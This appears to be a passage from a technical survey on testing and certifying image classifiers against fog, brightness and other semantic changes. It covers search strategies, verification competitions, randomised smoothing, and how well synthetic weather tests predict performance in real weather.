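At 1,000 images per second, the last row would take 81 days for a single photograph. Its count also assumes that L still limits the change when all eight parameters move by a full unit at once. If L applies to straight-line distance instead, the corners of a cell are √8 times as far from its midpoint, and the count rises to about 28 trillion. Robey and colleagues' weather generators have eight parameters for traffic signs, so a full grid is already impractical for them.

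Finding a valid L is difficult even with one parameter. In uniform fog, a grey image with every value at 0.4 moves a 2-norm distance of 194 as the transmission falls from 1 to 0. If the margin changes by at most K per unit of pixel distance, then L = 194·K per unit of transmission, so L = 20 requires K to be about 0.1. The simplest bound on K is the product of the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a difference, but for a deep network this product is usually far too large to be useful. Testers can instead estimate L from the steepest change they observe between grid points, but the margin may change faster somewhere in between, so a grid that relies on this estimate can test the range thoroughly but can't prove that it contains no failures.

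### Random draws and gradient search

Even without L, a grid with spacing h finds every unbroken stretch of failures at least h long. Random draws can miss such a stretch. If the classifier fails on one stretch covering 5% of the range, testing the midpoints of 20 equal intervals always finds it, while 20 random draws miss it 36% of the time. It takes 90 random draws to reduce the chance of a miss to 1%.

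With eight parameters, whether random search or a grid is more efficient depends on the shape of the failure region. Suppose only one parameter matters, and the classifier fails on 5% of that parameter's range. Ninety random draws give a 99% chance of finding a failure, but a grid with 20 values per parameter needs 25.6 billion runs. Now suppose the classifier fails only when every parameter lies in a particular half of its range. This region covers 0.4% of the space, so random search needs about 1,180 draws for a 99% chance of finding a failure, while a grid with two values per parameter finds one in at most 256 runs.

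Gradient search, which follows the margin downhill in small steps, needs few runs even with many parameters, so attacks on pixels rely on it. Along a single semantic direction, it can miss a failure that a coarse grid would find:

| δ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.3 |

A gradient search that starts at δ = 0 and takes small steps stops near δ = 0.2, because moving either way raises the margin. The six-point grid finds the failure at 0.8. Restarting the gradient search from several random settings would probably find it too. Some generators also have no useful gradient. For example, the rain generator of Halder and colleagues takes each streak from a database, so the image changes abruptly when a different streak becomes the best match.

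Robey and colleagues reported that classifiers trained with random draws mostly outperformed those trained with gradient search, but they did not compare how many failures each method found.

An annual contest for programs that prove properties of neural networks allows a broader comparison between searching and proving. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a deliberately simple entrant, SuperSimple, which runs a gradient search for counterexamples and then makes one quick attempt at a proof. In the main track it found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for the winner, α,β-CROWN, but it proved only 544 properties, compared with the winner's 1,982. The basic search therefore came much closer to the winner's total than the basic proof method did. However, most of these tasks have nothing to do with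 weather or lighting, and the organisers counted 14 of SuperSimple's answers as incorrect or lacking a counterexample.

SobolBox, another entrant, spreads its test points more evenly than random draws would, without needing a full grid. It then searches near the points where the network's outputs are highest or lowest. If it finds no violation, it can report that the property holds, but its developer calls such results "high-confidence but unsound", because a failure may still lie between the points. The contest also includes SoundnessBench, a set of tasks in which the designers planted counterexamples that gradient search has trouble finding. Because the designers know where these failures are, they can detect when a verifier wrongly reports a proof that none exist.

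### Correct in all but a few conditions

A tester who can't prove that a classifier never fails may be able to show that it fails rarely. For a photograph x with label y, this requirement is

P[ f(G(x, δ)) = y ] ≥ 1 − ρ,

where P is the probability over random conditions δ and ρ is the fraction of failures the tester will accept. Setting ρ to zero essentially gives the worst case. Robey, Chamon, Pappas and Hassani proposed this idea in 2022 under the name probabilistic robustness, and Robey's thesis devotes a chapter to it.

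The requirement applies to each photograph separately, so it differs from average accuracy. Suppose one classifier fails in 1% of conditions on each of 100 photographs, and another fails in every condition on one photograph and never on the rest. Both have an average accuracy of 99%. With ρ = 2%, the first classifier meets the requirement on all 100 photographs and the second on 99. The first classifier's worst-case accuracy is zero, because that measure counts a photograph as correct only if the classifier is right in every condition.

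Random draws are enough to check the requirement. If a classifier failed in 1% of conditions or more, it would pass 299 independent draws in a row less than 5% of the time. So 299 correct answers show, with 95% confidence, that it fails in less than 1% of conditions. The number of draws needed is the same for one parameter as for eight. Lowering the failure threshold ρ from 1% to 0.1% raises it to 2,995.

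Training for this requirement directly is difficult because a small change to the network's weights usually leaves the number of failures unchanged, so there is no gradient to follow. One substitute is the average loss over the worst fraction ρ of conditions, known in finance as conditional value at risk. Training on the worst of ten random draws for each image has a similar effect, because the worst draw is, on average, worse than 10/11 of all conditions.

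Like an average over fog levels, the requirement depends on how the tester draws δ. Consider a classifier that fails only between β = 0.115 and 0.12, in a test covering β = 0.01 to 0.12. It fails on 4.5% of draws if the tester draws uniformly in β, but on only 0.4% if the tester draws uniformly in visibility. With ρ = 1%, it passes only when the draws are uniform in visibility. Even if the draws match the local weather records, the permitted failures may all occur in the thickest fog, where a car could drive for an hour.

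### Joining the generator and the classifier

A failure rate below 1% still allows failures. To exclude them completely over a learned perturbation set, Wu and colleagues joined the generator and the classifier into one network. They used autoencoder generators of the kind that Wong and Kolter had introduced. For a fixed photograph x, the joined network is

Q(z) = f( g(μ(x) + σ(x)·z, x) ).

The prior's mean μ(x) and spread σ(x) are fixed for each photograph, so the only free input is the latent code z. The task is to prove that Q outputs the correct label for every z with ‖z‖ ≤ ε. This has the same form as proving robustness to pixel noise, with a few latent numbers in place of the pixels, so existing verification programs can in principle handle it.

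Most of these programs are designed for networks of ReLU units. A ReLU outputs its input if the input is positive (the unit is "on") and zero otherwise (the unit is "off"), so it is linear in each state. Once the program has fixed which units are on, the whole network is linear, and the program can check exactly whether a wrong label is possible. With k undecided units there are up to 2ᵏ cases, but simple bounds often determine the state of most units or rule out many cases at once.

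Image generators usually end in sigmoids, which turn any number v into a brightness between 0 and 1 using the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ). The sigmoid is curved everywhere, so a finite number of on-or-off cases can't describe it exactly. The generators of Wu and colleagues have one sigmoid per output value, which means 784 for an MNIST handwritten digit and 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 photograph.

Earlier verifiers replaced each sigmoid with the region between two straight lines that enclose the curve. For example, if v lies between −2 and 2, one valid pair of lines allows any output from 0.33 to 0.67 at v = 0, where the true output is 0.5. If no point in these regions leads to a wrong label, the proof is valid, because the regions include everything the real network can do. But if some point does, it may describe an image that the generator can't produce. Such a spurious counterexample proves nothing,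 and earlier methods couldn't continue after finding one because they approximated each sigmoid only once.

### Refinement from spurious counterexamples

Wu and colleagues use each spurious counterexample to tighten the approximation. Suppose the verifier finds a wrong label by assuming that one sigmoid outputs 0.35 at v = 0. The method then adds a bound made of two line segments that meet at the true point, v = 0 and output 0.5:

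output ≥ 0.5 + 0.25·v for v ≤ 0, and output ≥ 0.5 + 0.19·v for v > 0.

The sigmoid lies on or above both segments between −2 and 2, so the approximation still includes everything the real network can do, but it no longer includes an output of 0.35 at v = 0. The new bound has two linear pieces, like a ReLU, so the verifier can handle it. The verifier then tries the proof again.

Adding a bound for every inaccurate sigmoid would slow the verifier, so the method adds at most 30 bounds in the first round and doubles this limit in each later one. It stops when it has proved the property, when the counterexample turns out to be real, or when time runs out. This approach is called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. Wu and colleagues prove that the method never declares a false property true, but not that it finishes within any given number of rounds.

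To measure what refinement adds, they raised ε in steps of 0.02 and recorded the largest value each method could prove for each of 100 test images, with 20 minutes per attempt. The tests used shear, which slants a digit sideways, and CIFAR-10 fog. For one pair of digit networks, the average was 0.104 with the sigmoids enclosed and no case analysis, 0.139 with case analysis of the ReLUs added, and 0.157 with refinement of the sigmoids added as well. For one pair of fog networks, the three averages were 0.219, 0.273 and 0.287.

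Over all ten pairs, case analysis increased the radius by 25 to 41%, and refinement added another 5 to 13%, a gain of less than one search step on average. Refinement made a larger difference on sigmoid digit classifiers tested against pixel noise. For one of these, it raised the number of images with a proof from 57 to 96.

### What the proofs cover

Wu and colleagues then tested ordinarily trained classifiers against ten learned changes. The table shows how many of 100 images they could certify, meaning they proved the classifier correct over the whole latent ball.

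| Images and change | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST, contrast | 90 | 85 | 74 |
| MNIST, blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| MNIST, scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| MNIST, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| MNIST, shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10, brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10, contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

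Changes to brightness values were much easier to certify at ε = 0.5 than changes that move parts of a digit, and fog was the hardest of the four CIFAR-10 changes to certify. Wu and colleagues suggest using such results to find the changes to which a network is most vulnerable. The results may not rank vulnerability reliably, because an image may lack a certificate either because a counterexample exists or because verification ran out of time. Each change also has its own generator, so ε = 0.2 may mean a mild change in brightness but a strong shear.

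Another experiment compared how well networks trained with different methods handle sheared digits. It measured accuracy on sheared digits over the full test set, and the certified shares over 500 images that each network had classified correctly. Invariant risk minimisation trains on several collections of images and favours features that predict the label equally well in all of them.

| Training method | Accuracy on sheared digits | Certified, ε = 0.05 | Certified, ε = 0.1 |
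|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.6% | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 78.7% | 91.4% | 37.0% |
| P-norm adversarial training | 79.5% | 91.0% | 73.8% |
| Generated images added (MDA) | 96.5% | 97.2% | 86.6% |

Adding generated images gave the best result in every column. The two middle rows have almost the same accuracy, but at ε = 0.1 the p-norm-trained network has twice as many certificates. Wu and colleagues conclude that accuracy can be a poor guide to robustness. The difference may also arise because one network is harder to verify. Counting the real counterexamples for each network would help distinguish these explanations.

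### When the generator is wrong

A counterexample from the joined network is a latent code, and a person has to look at the image it produces to tell whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. If the image is a legible, slanted 7 and the classifier outputs 1, the fault is the classifier's. A smear means the generator failed, and Wu and colleagues suggest collecting more training data for that part of the latent space. They argue that people should check both the generated changes and the counterexamples, much as verification teams in industry keep revising their specifications with product teams.

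A successful proof produces no image to inspect, so a poor generator can go unnoticed. In the extreme case, a generator could ignore z and always return the original photograph. Every correctly classified photograph would then receive a certificate for any ε, although the proof would not cover any foggy images. A generator that never produces thick fog has the same problem to a lesser degree. Measuring the generator's approximation error on held-out pairs, as Wong and Kolter did, can reveal such problems before anyone relies on the proof.

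### Proofs for brightness and contrast

Brightness and contrast have exact formulas, so a proof about them doesn't depend on how well a generator has learned them. For a fixed photograph x, the changed image is c·x + b, where c sets the contrast and b the brightness. This formula is a linear layer with two inputs, c and b, and one output for each pixel value. If the tester places this layer in front of the classifier, a verifier only has to cover a small rectangle of values for c and b.

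The layer matters because it makes the pixels change together. Suppose two pixels have brightness 0.6 and 0.4, and a classifier is correct as long as the first is brighter. Under a brightness shift of up to 0.3 either way, their difference stays 0.2, so the classifier never fails. If the verifier is given only each pixel's range, 0.3 to 0.9 for the first and 0.1 to 0.7 for the second, it has to allow for a difference of −0.4, and the proof fails.

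*Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra et al., 2020) builds this idea into a tool called Semantify-NN. The tool puts layers for changes such as brightness, contrast, hue and rotation in front of a classifier and passes the combined network to an existing verifier. Rotation and hue are not linear in their parameters, so the tool also splits their ranges into small pieces.

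MetaRoom, a VNN-COMP task, illustrates the drawback of treating pixels separately. A camera moves or turns slightly in a room, and a single parameter describes the change. But the verifier receives only the minimum and maximum of each of 5,376 pixel values during the movement. Larger movements would widen all these ranges at once, which may be one reason the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees.

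### Smoothing over a parameter

Verifiers have to analyse every unit of a network, which limits how large the network can be, whereas randomised smoothing only has to run it. To classify an image, the smoothed classifier runs the network on many randomly changed copies of the image and returns the most common label.

Suppose the random change is a brightness shift b drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s, and the network gives the correct label with probability p. If someone has already shifted the image by b₀, the total shift is b₀ + b, which is the same distribution moved by b₀. Moving it can make errors more common only to a limited extent. The correct label keeps its majority as long as

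|b₀| < s·Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normal variable falls with probability p. With s = 0.2 and p = 0.99, the certified range is 0.47 either way, and with p = 0.9 it is 0.26. A tester can only estimate p from random draws, so the guarantee holds with a stated confidence. With 299 correct answers out of 299, p is at least 0.99 with 95% confidence.

The argument requires brightness shifts to add exactly, and clipping pixel values to the range from 0 to 1 breaks this. For example, brightening a pixel of 0.9 by 0.3 gives 1 after clipping, and darkening it by 0.3 then gives 0.7 instead of 0.9. The certificate is exact only if the software keeps values that fall outside this range. The same argument applies to contrast changes, which multiply, because their logarithms add.

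Fog also fits this scheme. Applying Koschmieder's law with density β₁ and then again with β₂ gives the same image as applying it once with β₁ + β₂. Since fog density can't be negative, the random fog has to come from a one-sided distribution, such as an exponential one. Suppose its mean is β = 0.02, and a network recognises a sign in every fog up to β = 0.05 and in none that is thicker. On the clear photograph, it is then correct for 92% of the random fogs. For exponential noise with mean m, the correct label keeps its majority in any existing fog up to

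m·ln( 1/(2(1 − p)) ),

which here is about β = 0.036, or a visibility of 83 metres. The certified range is shorter than the network's own limit of 0.05 because the smoothed classifier adds more fog before it votes. It would also need a depth map for every image it classifies, and rounding in the image file would make the sum of densities slightly inexact.

Rotation is harder because each rotation estimates new pixel values from neighbouring ones, so turning an image by 10 degrees twice is not quite the same as turning it once by 20. In *TSS* (2021), Li and colleagues handle such changes by checking a dense set of angles. They also add pixel noise while smoothing, so that the certificate at each angle covers the slightly different images between that angle and the next.

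Wong and Kolter applied smoothing to the latent codes of their learned sets. Their guarantee also holds only with high probability, whereas Wu and colleagues' guarantee is certain if the verifier has no errors. All such smoothing certificates apply to the vote over noisy samples, not to the original network, so a car that relied on one would have to run its network hundreds of times for every frame.

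### How far verification has scaled

VNN-COMP has included a task based on the work of Wu and colleagues since at least 2023. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) describes a generator that shears handwritten digits and feeds them to an MNIST classifier. The verifier has to prove that the label is correct for every point in a latent ball. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) lists the task among those that several tools attempted, and it was also in the main track in 2025 and 2026. The 2026 task, still labelled "dist_shift_2023" in the results, used MNIST digits and shear, with one network, 72 cases and an average of five minutes per case.

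The networks in this task have fewer than a million weights, while a ResNet-50 has about 25 million. The certified sets are also small. The task has 792 inputs, which is consistent with 784 pixels plus eight latent numbers. If so, and if ε limits each latent number separately, a radius of 0.5 includes only about 0.05% of codes drawn at random from the prior, and a radius of 0.1 includes about two in a billion. A limit on the 2-norm would include even fewer. These shares probably understate how much real variation the proofs cover, because real changes may lie closer to the centre than random codes do.

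Other tasks in the contest use larger networks that include a generator. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe one in which a GAN draws the view from a car with another vehicle ahead. The generator takes the distance to that vehicle and four numbers for the surroundings, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier must prove that the estimate stays close to the input distance. These networks have up to 68 million weights, but the pictures are at most 64 by 64 pixels, and each case covers only a small range of the five inputs. Another task joins a generator to the controller of a taxiing aircraft. Two inputs describe the aircraft's position and heading, and two latent numbers vary the surroundings.

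Both tasks show that verifiers can accept a generator with a few inputs even when the network that follows it is large, though neither tests recognition in fog. A natural next task would be to put a fog generator with one or two parameters in front of a small sign classifier.

Computing time remains a serious limit. For the 2026 contest, the organisers included CIFAR-10 classifiers whose training was meant to make proofs easier. In preparatory tests with pixel noise of 2/255, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds per image and still ran out of time on 14% of the images for one of these networks.

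Whether a proof can be trusted also depends on the program that produced it. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT and 58 from nnenum that were incorrect or lacked a counterexample, compared with one from the competition's winner. A proof also usually assumes exact arithmetic, but the real network rounds every step, so the results can differ near the boundary between two labels. The organisers hope eventually to require each verifier to output a proof that another program can check.

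## From passing a generated test to being robust in real weather

Suppose a sign classifier is correct on every image in a generated fog test that runs from clear air to a visibility of 100 metres. Its developer would like to conclude that it will recognise signs in real fog of the same density. That conclusion needs five premises:

1. The generator can produce the fog that cameras record on real roads.
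2. Each generated image still shows what its label names.
3. Only the fog differs between the clear image and the generated one.
4. Errors on generated images predict errors on real ones.
5. The tested range covers the conditions in which the classifier will run.

Any of them can fail while the others hold. Most published evidence is about whether errors on generated images also occur on real ones, because researchers can check that directly with real photographs.

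### Whether the generator produces real fog

Robey and colleagues tested in a small experiment how much a generator's quality matters. They trained MUNIT to turn low-contrast photographs of house numbers into high-contrast ones, and saved eight copies of the generator after between 10 and 4,000 training steps. With each copy they trained classifiers by MRT, which picks the worst of ten random draws, and tested them on high-contrast photographs. The classifiers' accuracy rose with the number of steps the generator had been trained for. The copy saved after 10 steps produced random noise, and classifiers trained with it were roughly as accurate as those trained in the ordinary way. For the same task, they report 55.9% accuracy with ordinary training and 74.3% with MRT, so a good generator raised accuracy by about 18 percentage points.

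The experiment concerns contrast rather than weather, and it uses training steps as a proxy for realism. It also measures how useful a generator is for training, not for testing. A useless generator wastes a training run, but in a test it gives a wrong result. Every classifier fails if the generator outputs noise, and nearly every classifier passes if its fog is too thin. Robey and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees that a learned generator will reflect natural conditions.

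The remedy is to compare generated fog with real fog in the same place. For *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) drove the same Swiss routes in bad weather and in clear daylight, and used GPS to match the frames. The collection contains 4,006 bad-weather photographs, 1,000 of them foggy, each with a clear view of the same scene. A tester can add fog to the clear photograph and see how closely the result resembles the real foggy one. It would be better to compare how much contrast fixed objects such as buildings have lost than to compare the images pixel by pixel, because the traffic has moved and the camera is in a slightly different position.

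### Whether the label and the rest of the scene survive

CNS-Bench needed a filter to remove images that no longer showed the object. Tests on street scenes have a subtler version of this problem, because every pixel has its own label. Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, trained an add-on to Stable Diffusion that generates a street scene from a label map, using only clear-weather photographs from Cityscapes. They then added "in fog" or "in snow" to the prompt and used the label map as ground truth, which assumes that new weather leaves every label valid. They concede that this is doubtful for snow, because whether a snow-covered pavement still counts as pavement depends on the annotation policy.

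The ACDC annotators dealt with such cases in two stages. First they labelled the bad-weather photograph alone and left blank whatever they could not identify with certainty. Then they used the clear photograph and the original video to fill in or correct what they could, and recorded which pixels had changed. The work took 3.3 hours per image. Sakaridis and colleagues also calculated a score that rewards a network for low confidence on those doubtful pixels. When they supplied the correct map of doubtful pixels, one network's score rose from 63.6% to 67.9% in fog and from 52.2% to 61.1% at night. So some of the network's apparent failures were in places where people could not be sure from the photograph either. Testers can do the same with generated images by having someone label the foggy version before seeing the clear one, then scoring the doubtful areas separately.

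A generator can also change things unrelated to fog. Loiseau and colleagues generate a whole new street from the label map, so the buildings, paintwork and road surface change along with the weather, and any of these changes might cause a network to make errors. To control for this, a tester can generate the same scene without fog by the same method and attribute only the additional drop in performance to the fog.

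Loiseau and colleagues ran a control of this kind in another experiment. They inserted objects that the networks had never learned, such as zebras and sofas, into street photographs to see whether the networks became uncertain. For the control, they inserted ordinary cars. The networks reacted to the generated cars much as they did to real ones, which suggests that the unfamiliar objects, rather than the editing, caused the uncertainty.

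Comparisons between real photographs also need controls. In ACDC, the camera was in front of the windscreen in clear weather and behind it in fog, rain and snow, so comparing the clear and foggy photographs measures the combined effect of the fog and the windscreen.

To find out what fog does to a classifier, a tester wants nothing else to change. But on a real foggy morning, drivers also switch on their headlamps, the road is damp, and fewer people are out cycling. A generator that changes only the fog therefore makes the effect of fog easier to isolate, but the test results may be less accurate at predicting how the classifier will perform in real fog.

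### Training on synthetic fog, testing on real fog

If synthetic fog resembles real fog in the ways that affect a network's performance, training on it should help in real fog. Sakaridis and colleagues found gains of two or three points on their 101 photographs of foggy roads. ACDC provided a larger test set of 500 foggy photographs. The table gives the overlap score for several published segmentation networks.

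| Training images | Score in real fog |
|---|---|
| Clear Cityscapes photographs (RefineNet) | 46.4% |
| Synthetic fog on Cityscapes | 45.6% |
| Synthetic fog and real foggy photographs | 51.2% |
| Night-time driving photographs | 50.7% |
| Labelled real fog from ACDC (RefineNet) | 63.6% |

The gain from synthetic fog alone disappeared. Adding real foggy photographs helped, but adding night photographs helped almost as much. An improvement in fog is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned about fog in particular. The network may just have become less dependent on clear daylight.

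Training on labelled real fog was far more effective, scoring 17 points above training on clear images. Part of that gain must come from learning ACDC's camera and Swiss roads, since the training and test photographs share both. The rows differ in training method as well as in images.

Clear-weather scores also predicted performance in real fog poorly. HRNet, a newer design than RefineNet, scored 80.4% on Cityscapes. But when trained on clear photographs and tested on ACDC's fog images, it scored only 38.4%, eight points below RefineNet.

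### Correlations between synthetic and real scores

Another approach is to score many networks on both synthetic and real images and calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores. The correlation is 1 if the pairs of scores lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relationship.

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. They first removed the effect of ordinary accuracy. For example, if networks with 80% accuracy on ImageNet usually reach 68% on a newly collected set of photographs, one that reaches 71% has an "effective robustness" of 3 points. They then examined whether networks with high effective robustness to synthetic changes also have it on real photographs.

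Robustness to synthetic changes mostly did not predict robustness to natural ones. On ImageNetV2, a repeat of the original ImageNet test collection, the correlation was 0.24 for average accuracy on image corruptions and −0.05 for p-norm attacks. The first accounts for only about 6% of the variation between networks. Some single corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted better than the average did. But training on brightness changes or blur did not give networks much effective robustness on the new photographs, so the link doesn't seem to be causal. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) gives a method for choosing sets of corruptions that predict natural robustness better than the existing benchmarks.

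The natural shifts in this comparison included re-collected photographs, household objects in unusual positions, neighbouring video frames and images chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them, but none involved weather. The result therefore shows that robustness to synthetic changes doesn't carry over to every natural shift, and leaves open whether robustness to synthetic fog predicts robustness to real fog. The classifiers also all date from 2020 or earlier, so their accuracies are out of date.

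Loiseau and colleagues tested the weather question directly by comparing the scores of 40 public segmentation networks, all trained only on Cityscapes, on generated images and on ACDC. The next table shows the results for fog. The middle column is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two collections of images by the features a trained network extracts from them. Lower values mean the collections look more alike.

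| Test images | FID to real fog | Correlation with scores in real fog |
|---|---|---|
| Clear Cityscapes photographs | 184.8 | 0.78 |
| Fog in the style of ImageNet-C | 191.1 | 0.70 |
| Fog from Koschmieder's law | 182.8 | 0.82 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 163.3 | 0.77 |
| SDXL, a larger version | not given | 0.89 |

The first row is the baseline, because clear photographs need no extra work. Fog that ignores distance did worse than no fog, and Stable Diffusion 1.5, the generator used for most of the study, did no better. Only the physical fog and SDXL did better than clear photographs. With 40 networks, a correlation of 0.78 has a 95% interval from roughly 0.62 to 0.88, so the physical fog's lead could be due to chance, though SDXL's lead is more convincing.

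A generator can evidently produce more realistic fog without better predicting results in real fog. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has by far the best FID of the three fog generators with a published value, but the physical fog predicted those results slightly better.

Generated images were more useful where the weather or light differed more from a clear day. At night, their correlation reached 0.85, more than twice that of clear photographs. Stable Diffusion 1.5 reached 0.86 for rain and 0.85 for snow.

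Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, made a similar comparison using the ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 3. Averaged over all 15 corruptions, the synthetic scores had a correlation of 0.759 with scores on ACDC. The individual conditions varied widely:

| Synthetic change | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
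| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the average that researchers do not need to photograph bad weather, but their own figure for fog contradicts this. Oddly, synthetic frost, which lays a picture of ice crystals over the scene, predicts performance in real fog better than synthetic fog does.

The fog figure is half the 0.70 that Loiseau and colleagues found for the same kind of fog. The two studies used different networks, which may explain the gap, since a correlation is higher when the networks range from very weak to very strong than when they are all of similar quality. The severity of the fog may also have differed.

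The same point helps reconcile these results with those of Taori and colleagues. Good networks tend to do well on everything, so raw scores on almost any two sets of street images will be correlated, which is why clear photographs alone reach 0.78. Taori and colleagues removed the effect of this shared quality before calculating their correlations, and little correlation remained. The newer studies did not remove it, although the clear-photograph row in the work of Loiseau and colleagues serves a similar purpose. A stricter test would measure how well scores on synthetic fog predict scores on real fog among networks with equal clear-weather scores. On the present evidence, the best recent generators probably pass that test for night and possibly for fog, while the fog in ImageNet-C does not.

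### Whether the tested range matches the road

Even a perfect generator can produce the wrong mixture of conditions. The same problem occurs in ACDC, a dataset of real photographs. Sakaridis and colleagues kept only the stretches of video with intense weather, chose complex and varied scenes from them, and collected about the same number of images for fog, night, rain and snow. They also recorded each condition separately, so the foggy photographs show neither darkness nor rain. These choices make ACDC a demanding benchmark, but a model's error rate on it is not its error rate in everyday driving around Zurich.

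An ordinary collection has the opposite weakness. The ACDC team found 765 images with snow and 23 with fog among the 10,000 labelled street photographs in BDD100K, a large American driving collection. A network could fail on every foggy image and lose less than a quarter of a percentage point of average accuracy.

Weather records can supply the weights for an average, and they also show which conditions to expect in the intended region. The developer can then extend the test to cover those conditions or restrict where the system may operate. If the tests stop at a visibility of 100 metres, the car needs a way to detect that visibility has dropped to 80 metres.

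### Ranking classifiers and estimating an error rate

How much these premises matter depends on what the developer wants to know. A developer choosing between two classifiers only needs a test that ranks them correctly. Suppose three classifiers score 90%, 85% and 80% in generated fog and 60%, 55% and 50% in real fog. The generated test ranks them correctly, and the correlation between the two sets of scores is 1, but the test underestimates every error rate by 30 percentage points.

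Ranking is therefore the easier task, and it is what the correlation studies measure. But a high correlation across 40 networks, from small ones designed for phones to large transformers, is weak evidence for the order of two finalists that are one point apart. The average over all classes can also hide weak predictions for the objects that matter most. Loiseau and colleagues calculated the correlation in fog separately for each class. It was 0.83 for trucks and 0.73 for cars, but 0.56 for people, 0.33 for traffic signs and 0.27 for riders. Their test would therefore be little help in choosing a network to read signs in fog, although the correlation for signs at night was 0.82.

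About 500 generated images were enough for stable correlations. Generating each image took about four seconds on an ordinary graphics card, or just over half an hour for the whole set. Labelling 500 real photographs to ACDC's standard would take 1,650 hours.

Estimating an error rate requires much more. The classifier has to fail as often on generated images as on real ones at each level of fog, and each level has to count in proportion to how often it occurs. Suppose the error rate is 2% in thin fog, 10% in moderate fog and 40% in dense fog, and these levels make up 80%, 18% and 2% of foggy hours. The overall rate is 4.2%. Weighting the three levels equally, as many benchmarks do, would give 17.3%. Weather records can supply the shares, but the error rates have to come from images that are as hard as real ones, and no generator in these studies has been shown to produce them.

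### Correcting the estimate with real photographs

A small number of real photographs can correct a biased generated test. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced the method, prediction-powered inference, in 2023 to combine many machine predictions with a few reliable measurements. In a weather test, the results on generated images take the place of the predictions.

The tester needs two collections. The large one has N clear photographs with generated fog. The small one has n pairs, each consisting of a real foggy photograph and a clear photograph of the same place, to which the generator adds fog of the same density. Let s be 1 if the classifier is wrong on a generated image and 0 if it is right, and let r be the same for a real image. The corrected error rate is

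(average of s over the N images) + (average of r − s over the n pairs).

The first term is the result of the generated test, and the second is that test's measured bias. If the classifier fails more often in real fog than in generated fog, the second term raises the estimate by the difference. The estimate is right on average however poor the generator is, as long as both collections are random samples of the same kinds of scene and fog.

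What a good generator contributes is precision. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 13% of 10,000 generated images. In 200 pairs, it is wrong on 40 real photographs (20%) and on 24 generated ones (12%). The bias is 8 points, so the corrected estimate is 21%. Its standard error depends on whether the classifier fails on the same scenes in both versions:

| In 200 pairs | Failures mostly match | Failures match less often |
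|---|---|---|
| Wrong on both versions | 22 | 16 |
| Wrong only on the real photograph | 18 | 24 |
| Wrong only on the generated image | 2 | 8 |
| Standard error, real photographs alone | 2.8 points | 2.8 points |
| Standard error, corrected estimate | 2.2 points | 2.8 points |

In the middle column, the 200 pairs are as informative as about 330 real photographs alone. In the last column, the 10,000 generated images add no information. If the failures matched even less often, the corrected estimate would be less precise than one from the real photographs alone. A later refinement prevents this by multiplying s by a weight between 0 and 1 in both terms. With the best weight, the standard errors are about 2.1 and 2.6 points.

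In practice, the premise about matching errors means that a generator is useful for estimating error rates to the extent that a classifier fails on the same scenes in generated and real fog. A correlation between different networks' average scores on generated and real fog cannot show this, because the two tests can rank networks identically even if the networks fail on different scenes in each.

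The method has limits that matter for safety. It corrects the average over all the sampled fog, and the bias may be larger in dense fog, so a tester who wants a rate for dense fog needs enough real pairs from dense fog. Rare failures remain hard to measure. If the classifier makes no mistakes on 200 real photographs, its true error rate could still be as high as 1.5%, and generated images can lower that upper limit only with further assumptions. The pairs must also be a random sample. Those in ACDC are unsuitable for estimating a rate on the road because they over-represent intense weather by design.

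### Generated weather in the development of driving systems

Lambertenghi and colleagues applied 32 types of image change, including fog and snow, to one component of a driving system, a segmentation network, and to a complete driving system, a network that steers and controls speed in a simulator. They tested the driving network in two simulators, using a separate copy trained on drives in each. Both copies completed all ten test roads when the images were unaltered. The researchers then applied each type of change at five strengths on every road, which makes 50 drives per type in each simulator. The table shows how many failed.

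| Change | Failed drives, Udacity simulator | Failed drives, Donkey Car simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 23 | 5 |
| Snow | 35 | 2 |
| Contrast | 5 | 24 |

The same change had very different effects in the two simulators, and fog and contrast even ranked in the opposite order. If results in one simulator don't predict results in the other, results in either probably won't predict results on a road. The segmentation test would not have revealed the failures in snow, because snow lowered that network's overlap score only from 0.66 to 0.64. The two networks do different jobs, which is a reason to test the whole system as well as its parts.

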